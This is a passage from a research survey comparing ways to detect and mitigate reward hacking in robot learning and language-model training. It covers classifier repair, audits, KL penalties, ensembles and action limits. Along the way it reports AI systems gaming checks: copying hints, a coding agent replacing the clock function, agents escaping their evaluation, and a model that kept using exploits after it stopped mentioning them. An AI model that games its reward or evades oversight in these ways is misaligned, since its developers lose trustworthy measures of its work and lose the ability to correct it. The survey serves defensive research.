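With the fixed classifier, the ant hardly got closer to its goal. VICE beat the true reward on two tasks because its score rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal. Part of its advantage may therefore come from better guidance rather than fewer exploits.

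VICE needs between 500 and 10,000 success examples in these tasks. With too few, the classifier can memorise them and treat a real success seen from an unfamiliar angle as an exploit. VICE also cannot reject a failure that looks exactly like a success on camera.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, adapted VICE to real robots and reduced the number of success examples to 80 images per task. They also added yes-or-no questions, which a person answers at fixed intervals during training. For each question, the algorithm picks the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those visited since the last question and asks whether the task is complete in that state.

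Researchers who choose examples for people to label often pick those the classifier is least sure about. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. A policy exploits false positives, which are among the states the classifier scores highly.

When Singh and colleagues combined VICE with asking a person whether a state was a success, a "yes" added a new success example, but a "no" changed nothing because the state already counted as a failure. The person's main job was therefore to stop the classifier from rejecting real successes. Without VICE, the classifier learned from both answers.

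The algorithm recalculates the reward whenever it reuses a stored step, so once the classifier has learned to reject an exploit, attempts that used it hours earlier lose their reward too.

The researchers tested four versions on a real arm that saw only camera images. The percentages are success rates over 10 trials.

| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book in an empty slot |
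|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 1.5 hours | About 4 hours | About 3 hours |
| Questions asked | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person labelled one state in 250 for the mug and the book, and one in 500 for the cloth. Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference from the frozen classifier is large. In simulation, where the researchers ran each version five times, the combined method was also the most reliable.

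The success rates do not show why the frozen classifier failed. Singh and colleagues argue that policies exploit such classifiers, but they do not report how many false positives occurred in the real runs. A classifier can also fail because its score gives the robot too little guidance.

### Near misses collected before training

More recent systems have mostly returned to frozen classifiers, but with better examples of failure. Luo and colleagues added examples when they found errors. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) used about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task to train robots to insert parts such as memory modules. An operator steered the arm and held down a button whenever the part was correctly in place.

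They deliberately included near misses, such as a part only partly inserted, a part sitting unevenly and a memory module touching the wrong slot. The classifier also had to be more than 85% confident before it gave any reward.

Near misses matter because the classifier checks every camera frame, and an attempt at inserting a peg lasts up to 150 steps. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 78% of failed 150-step attempts would earn some reward. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors cluster, but a low error rate per frame can still result in rewards for many failed attempts.

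The trained policies succeeded in 98–100% of trials on four tasks. Johannsmeier and Narang did not train a policy without the near misses, so the results do not show how much the near misses contributed. Demonstrations and human corrections, which Singh and colleagues' robots did not have, also kept the robot close to the intended behaviour.

Collecting near misses in advance spares people from answering questions about success during training and avoids mislabelling real successes as failures. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes VICE as an option in its software, but its experiments used ordinary classifiers or a hand-written reward and still reached 100% success on three tasks. A frozen classifier can evidently be enough for short tasks with a narrow search.

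The operator has to anticipate the near misses, however. Someone training a robot to open the middle drawer might record half-open drawers and slipped grips but not an open upper drawer. VICE would add images of that failure as soon as the policy produced them.

### New comparisons and repaired tests

In RLHF, the closest equivalent is to keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's rollouts and refitting the reward model to them. If the comparisons stop too early, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, as the Pong policy did by rallying endlessly.

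Collecting new comparisons takes more human effort than answering Singh and colleagues' questions. Their robots needed 25 to 75 answers, while Christiano and colleagues used about a thousand comparisons on some simulated tasks. Singh and colleagues also point out that two rollouts can be hard to compare early in training, when both are equally bad.

VICE's automatic labelling is hard to apply to text. A mug on a coaster looks much the same in every attempt, but what counts as a good answer depends on the prompt. If developers labelled everything the model wrote as bad and a set of human answers as good, the classifier would probably learn to recognise the model's style instead of its mistakes.

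New comparisons also help only if people recognise the exploit. The fresh user ratings behind the GPT-4o update probably increased sycophancy instead.

When the reward is an automatic check, developers repair the check. They look for suspicious rollouts among those that passed, work out how the model got its reward and block the exploit, for instance by making test files read-only or adding hidden tests. They can then test whether the new check rejects stored exploits and accepts known correct solutions. Such repairs helped the agents in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, but a repair often blocks only one exploit, as making the tests read-only did in *ImpossibleBench*.

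### Auditing a check that reads two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tests a method that corrects the training update rather than the faulty check. In its deliberately simple task, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. The check reads only the last two digits of the answer.

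Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right but whose first ten contain at least one error. Copying the hint therefore earns full reward for a wrong answer. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong final digit, so the exploit was already common when reinforcement learning began.

They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 answers per round. During training, they audited some of the answers that had passed, which means that they revealed whether the whole answer was correct. The audits provide an estimate of h, the direction in which changing the model's parameters makes exploits more likely. The check's verdicts provide an estimate of g, the direction that makes passing more likely. The simplest correction moves the parameters against h. But h and g can overlap, so this may also make correct answers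 less likely. Moya and colleagues remove the overlap and move against

v = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g.

A small step against v leaves the overall pass rate unchanged. In this task, every answer that passes is either correct or an exploit, so if the correction makes exploits less likely, it makes correct answers more likely by the same amount.

The table gives percentages of answers to new test prompts, averaged over five runs.

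| Training | Passing answers audited | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO only | None | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| Correction without overlap | All | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Simple correction | One in four | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Correction without overlap | One in four | 95.2 | 4.4 |

With GRPO alone, the pass rate rose to 99.4% while correct answers almost disappeared. Auditing a quarter of passing answers prevented this and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing.

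Removing the overlap helped only early on. After five rounds with full auditing, 85% of answers to a separate set of prompts were correct with the overlap removed, compared with 66% under the simple correction. By the end, the simple correction was at least as good. Moya and colleagues did not test the even simpler repair of setting the reward of every audited exploit to zero.

The audits in this experiment were free and always right because a program had access to the full answer. That program could have supplied the reward from the start. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of accurate labels can be enough, but it doesn't show that developers can get such labels on tasks where they need them.

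### What a faulty check cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues also prove that developers need some outside information about correctness. Two versions of the same training run could differ in whether every answer that passes the check is correct. The check returns the same results in both, and training uses only those results, so with the same random choices, both runs produce identical answers, rewards and parameter updates.

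A monitor that has only this record must give the same output whether or not there are exploits, so if it raises an alarm when there are exploits, it also raises a false alarm when there are none. Knowing that exploits exist does not identify them, because the record would be the same if the labels of the correct answers and the exploits were swapped. An update that reduces exploits under one labelling would therefore reduce correct answers under the other.

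The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness, but a particular monitor may still work. Someone who reads a program and sees that it quits before the tests run knows that it has not solved the task, but this knowledge comes from outside the record. VICE's success images and the answers to Singh and colleagues' questions also come from outside the record.

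Audits help for as long as they continue. Let q(t) be the share of exploits among passing answers at time t. Moya and colleagues show that

q(t) ≤ e^{−λκt} q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^{−λκt}),

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ a lower limit on how effective it remains and D an upper limit on the pressure towards exploits from the check. The initial share of exploits fades, but the limit levels off at D/(4λκ), because the faulty check keeps rewarding exploits. If the audits stop, nothing opposes that pressure. The result assumes exact gradients, a check that never changes and audits that cover every exploit the model produces.

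### How well these repairs transfer

The loop is the same for robots and language models, but correct labels are usually easier to get for robots. Almost anyone can see whether a mug is on a coaster, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted almost half of the incorrect programs a trained model wrote. If audits contain errors like these, the correction will miss the most convincing exploits.

Choosing what to label is also easier when scores vary. Singh and colleagues' rule of requesting a label for the highest-scoring state should work for a reward model that scores text. It doesn't work for a pass-or-fail check, because every passing answer has the same score. Developers then have to audit passing answers at random or use another signal, such as a monitor's flags. An exploit that makes up 5% of passing answers has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 72 random audits, but one that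 makes up 0.1% has a 7% chance.

A person can keep up with a physical robot's training. With Singh and colleagues' system, a person received a question every two to five minutes. In Moya and colleagues' experiment, exploits grew from 39% to 97% of answers within 320 answers, and a computer can generate answers much faster than a person can check them. Developers of language models and engineers who train robots in fast simulators may therefore have to pause training between rounds of labelling.

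Repairing the reward late may also leave the policy little to learn from, because GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group earns the same reward. After training with the two-digit check, only 2.2% of answers were correct. If developers fixed the check at that point, and correct answers were spread evenly over prompts, only 16% of groups of eight would contain a correct answer, compared with 95% before training. It may therefore be better to restart from an earlier version of the model after a late repair.

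Retraining can remove an exploit. Singh and colleagues' robots completed their tasks, and exploits became rare in Moya and colleagues' experiment, but both had accurate labels. If people miss some exploits when labeling, retraining removes the ones they see and keeps rewarding the rest. This risk is explicit in VICE, which trains the policy until the classifier cannot distinguish its images from images of success. If a loose grip looks the same as a firm one, both earn the same reward. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect, since the model mentioned its exploits less often but kept using them.

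Engineers can look for hidden exploits with a measurement that is not used in the reward or the labels. Once they use it to correct the reward, it is no longer independent, so they need another measurement to evaluate the next version.

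## Limiting what the policy can do and how far it is optimised

Repairing a reward fixes only the errors that somebody finds. Engineers can also restrict the policy without changing the reward, so that the policy has fewer opportunities to exploit errors nobody has found.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A reward is usually most reliable for the behaviour its designers had in mind when they wrote it or collected its training data. A policy that stays close to that behaviour avoids many of the situations where the reward is wrong.

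For robots, the trusted behaviour often comes from demonstrations or an existing controller. Ibarz and colleagues describe policies that both learn from the reward and imitate demonstrations. This generally keeps the policy near the demonstrations, but it may also prevent the policy from finding something better if the demonstrations are poor. In residual reinforcement learning, a scripted controller moves the robot and the learned policy adds corrections. These corrections can grow until they cancel the script, so the method restricts the policy only if engineers also limit the size of the corrections, as Yin and colleagues did.

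Language model developers use the KL penalty for the same purpose, and some robotics researchers have adopted it. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, with a KL penalty for diverging from a frozen copy trained only to imitate demonstrations. *VLAW* derives its policy update from a similar objective.

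The direction of the penalty affects what it prevents. The usual language model version, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over what the trained policy π does. The OpenVLA version, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over what the starting policy π₀ does. Suppose the starting policy chooses an exploit once in a million attempts and the trained policy chooses it half the time. The first version of the penalty is then about 6.2 and the second about 0.7. The second version mainly stops a policy from losing old behaviour, so it is weaker protection against new exploits.

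Even the usual KL penalty has a mixed record in language models. Gao and colleagues found that it had about the same effect as stopping training early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first, and tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies exploited the reward in similar ways at every weight.

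In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the KL penalty also slows training, and that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out for rule-based rewards. They propose penalising the squared length of the training gradient instead. They reason that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a slightly different answer would score much lower. In their experiments with language models, this method worked better than a KL penalty and stopped models from exploiting a judge of mathematics answers. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which fits many robot controllers better than text. Gradient regularisation gives no protection against a broad error, such as a check that passes every program that quits early.

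### Comparing where two policies go

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested the same kinds of penalty on control tasks and on RLHF. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy π₀ produces. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than π₀.

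Their penalty compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ describes how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. The χ² divergence between the new policy and the base policy is

χ² = E[μ_π / μ₀ − 1],

averaged over what the new policy does. Let G be the new policy's gain in true reward over π₀, and P its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under π₀. As long as the new policy does nothing that π₀ never does,

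G ≥ (1/r) · [P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.125. If the policy moved further for the same gain and χ² is 1, the lower limit is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². A second network estimates the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

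They compared this penalty with three others on five tasks. In one, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In another, set in a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

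| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
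| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one, but in the epidemic and insulin tasks, penalties on actions improved little or not at all on the base policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in every action, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty responds to the changed glucose levels. Small deviations in a robot's actions could add up in the same way and bring its hand to a different drawer.

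For a chatbot that writes a single answer, action and occupancy penalties are equivalent, so the RLHF experiment compares only the KL and χ² penalties. The χ² penalty grows much faster for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Each visit to a situation that the new policy reaches 1,000 times as often as the base policy adds about 7 to the KL average, but about 1,000 to the χ² average. In the RLHF experiment, however, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

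These results are good evidence that the general approach works in both settings, although none of the tasks involves a robot arm or a walking robot. The comparison also uses the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and developers normally cannot measure true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more for language models as they hold longer conversations and use tools.

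### Exploits that the starting policy already shows

This definition compares averages, as Skalse and colleagues' does, so the drawer experiment in *CriticHack* would not qualify as reward hacking if success is the true reward.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point offers little protection against an exploit that is already common. Raising an exploit's share of rollouts from 14% to 25% requires a KL divergence of only 0.04, whereas raising it from 0.01% to 25% requires at least 1.7. A KL penalty strong enough to block the increase from 14% would also block most useful learning.

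The reweighting formula also shows that a stronger penalty slows training's amplification of high-scoring failures but does not reverse it. With Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures grew with KL distance at every checkpoint. The final policies were about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that did not increase these failures, so distance alone would not have revealed the problem.

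### Lowering the reward where models disagree

Developers can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the output layer. They combined the scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

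- the mean;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and all score another answer 3. The first answer has the higher mean, 4 to 3, because one model scores it far too high. The second has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. It also scores higher under the third method with λ = 0.5, 3 to −4.

As in Gao and colleagues' study, a larger reward model was used in place of human raters. Coste and colleagues also made 25% of the labels wrong in some experiments, to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling, the two pessimistic methods prevented the eventual fall in true reward up to n = 12,500. With PPO, they reduced the fall, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Pessimism and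 a KL penalty therefore work better together than either does alone.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining seed than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. Even then, some exploits survived because all the members made similar errors. If all five models had scored the first answer 12, none of the three methods would have lowered its reward.

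An ensemble needs fewer computing resources when its members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three output layers and still reduced the decline seen with ordinary PPO. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of added weights worked better than giving it only its own output layer. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that more varied members help.

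Robotics engineers apply the same idea to models that predict what happens after an action. If the models' predictions differ, the robot can avoid the action or switch to a policy that returns it to a safe position. Ibarz and colleagues warn that accurate uncertainty estimates are hard to get from neural networks, though some projects have used them successfully on physical robots.

The models in an ensemble can share errors here too. Several world models trained on the humanoid robot's recordings might all wrongly predict a box in its empty hand. An ensemble of Robometer and RoboReward-8B could fail in the same way, since both gave high scores to opening the wrong drawer.

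Pessimism does not require an ensemble. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy against the worst one. In the notation above, the worst possible gain in true reward is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

For the earlier example with χ² = 0.25, this gives 0.14, slightly better than the 0.125 that Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees. Planning for the worst reward therefore again results in a penalty on distance. The method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in all the environments tested, as expected, because it optimises the worst case directly. It also had higher average reward and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

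### Changing the physics, the camera and the tests

An exploit that depends on one detail of the training setup stops working when that detail changes. Ha and colleagues describe simulated humanoids rewarded for moving forward, which often learn to vibrate their joints rapidly and glide. Domain randomisation makes such tricks less reliable by varying properties such as the robot's mass, friction, motor strength and delays. If an exploit earns 10 in one of ten versions of the simulator and nothing in the others, and the intended behaviour earns 5 in all of them, the exploit averages 1 and the intended behaviour averages 5. But flipping a Lego brick earns the reward whatever the brick weighs, so randomising the physics would not prevent it.

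More variation can make the task harder to learn. Ibarz and colleagues note that it may lower performance, though larger networks often help. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing*, cite earlier work in which excessive randomisation made policies overly cautious. They report that robotics teams have since turned to measuring the real robot more precisely. They did not run any experiments on randomisation themselves.

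Engineers can also vary the input a judge receives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot policy that never completed its task, although its reward from a vision-language model rose during training. A student project at Stanford University examined one possible cause by training a simulated arm to move its gripper to a red target, with the vision-language model Gemma 3 judging images from one camera. The judge's scores reflected sideways distance reasonably well but not depth. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay along the camera's line of sight, and only 7% of attempts reached the target.

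When half of the simulations used a front view and half a side view, success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended close to the target. These results come from a single simulated task in a course project, so the size of the improvement may differ in other settings. They are consistent with OpenAI's fix for the grasping robot, which also added depth cues.

For programs, the closest equivalent is to generate new test inputs for every attempt. A program that is correct on 60% of inputs passes ten random tests only 0.6% of the time, but one that returns an object that compares equal to everything still passes them all. The method also needs a trusted solution to calculate the expected outputs.

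Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. This is less reliable when the tests supply the training reward, because the policy can still learn by trial and error what passes them. Finding such exploits requires separate tests that are not part of the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) lists these among the usual methods when the true reward of each rollout is unknown.

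### Blocking actions instead of penalising them

A penalty discourages an action only if it is larger than the reward the action brings. If exceeding a force limit is penalised by 2 points and the resulting exploit adds 10, the policy still gains 8 points. A controller that caps the force at the limit removes this option.

Rewards for walking robots often include penalties on torque and mechanical power. For safety, Ibarz and colleagues prefer constraints, because penalties need careful tuning. In their walking projects, they limited how far the robot's body could tilt. The limits had no effect on the update as long as the robot stayed within them, so they did not interfere with the reward. Limits that are too strict can slow learning by preventing the policy from exploring.

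Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that a humanoid robot twice as large has half as much torque available relative to the stiffness its joints need. In large humanoids, random movements early in training therefore quickly reach the torque limits. The researchers first train a policy in a simplified simulator without these limits, joint friction or delays. They then train a second policy to imitate the motion in a realistic simulator, and run that second policy on the real robot. An exploit that depends on unlimited torque should fail at the second stage.

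Developers can restrict which files a coding agent may change and which computers it may reach. They can also restore the original tests before scoring a program and run the scoring code on a separate machine. If that machine measured the running time, the agent would no longer benefit from replacing the clock function, as o3 did. But each restriction blocks only some exploits, as the read-only tests in *ImpossibleBench* did.

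Software barriers are also less secure against a coding agent than against a robot arm. The arm's policy cannot rewrite the controller that limits its movements, but a coding agent can run commands, so it may find a flaw in the barrier, as the OpenAI agents that escaped their evaluation did.

Limits on actions cannot stop a language model from flattering or a robot from opening the wrong drawer, because these take only ordinary words and movements.

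### Which mitigations carry over

The table shows where the evidence for each mitigation comes from and what affects its use in the other setting.

| Mitigation | Evidence from | Use in the other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A general proof and simulated control | Little to shape when a language model's check rewards only the final answer |
| Repairing a hand-written check | Language models (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*) | Possible for robots if sensors can measure the missing condition |
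| Retraining a world model on exploits | Robots (Amigo and colleagues) | Cannot apply where a coding agent trains with real software and there is no learned model to repair |
| Counting visited states as failures | Robots (Fu and colleagues) | Hard for text, because a good answer depends on the prompt |
| Human labels or audits during training | Both (Singh and colleagues; Moya and colleagues) | Accurate labels are usually harder to get for text |
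| Checking the reward before training | Both (*CriticHack*; Shapira and colleagues) | Needs labelled examples of a known exploit in either setting |
| Re-rendered reward | Robots trained in simulation (*CriticHack*) | Cannot apply to text, which has no objects to put back; a penalty on agreement is a rough equivalent |
| Inoculation prompting | Language models | Cannot apply to a controller without language input; may suit vision-language-action models |
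| Staying close to a trusted policy | Control tasks and RLHF (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Applies to both, but is weak against exploits the starting policy already shows |
| Gradient regularisation | Language models (Ackermann and colleagues) | The theory suits robots with continuous actions |
| Ensembles | Both: reward models for text, prediction models for robots | Fail in both when all members share an error |
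| Domain randomisation | Robots (Ha and colleagues) | New test inputs for each attempt are the closest equivalent for programs |
| Several camera angles | A simulated robot arm | Cannot apply to text; a judge needs information from outside the answer |
| Hidden tests | Finished language models (*ImpossibleBench*) | Most robot policies cannot read their reward code, so there is nothing to hide; extra sensors can play the part of held-out tests |
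| Hard limits on actions | Both: movement limits for robots, read-only tests for finished language models | The limits must be specific to each setting, and a coding agent may be able to break software barriers |
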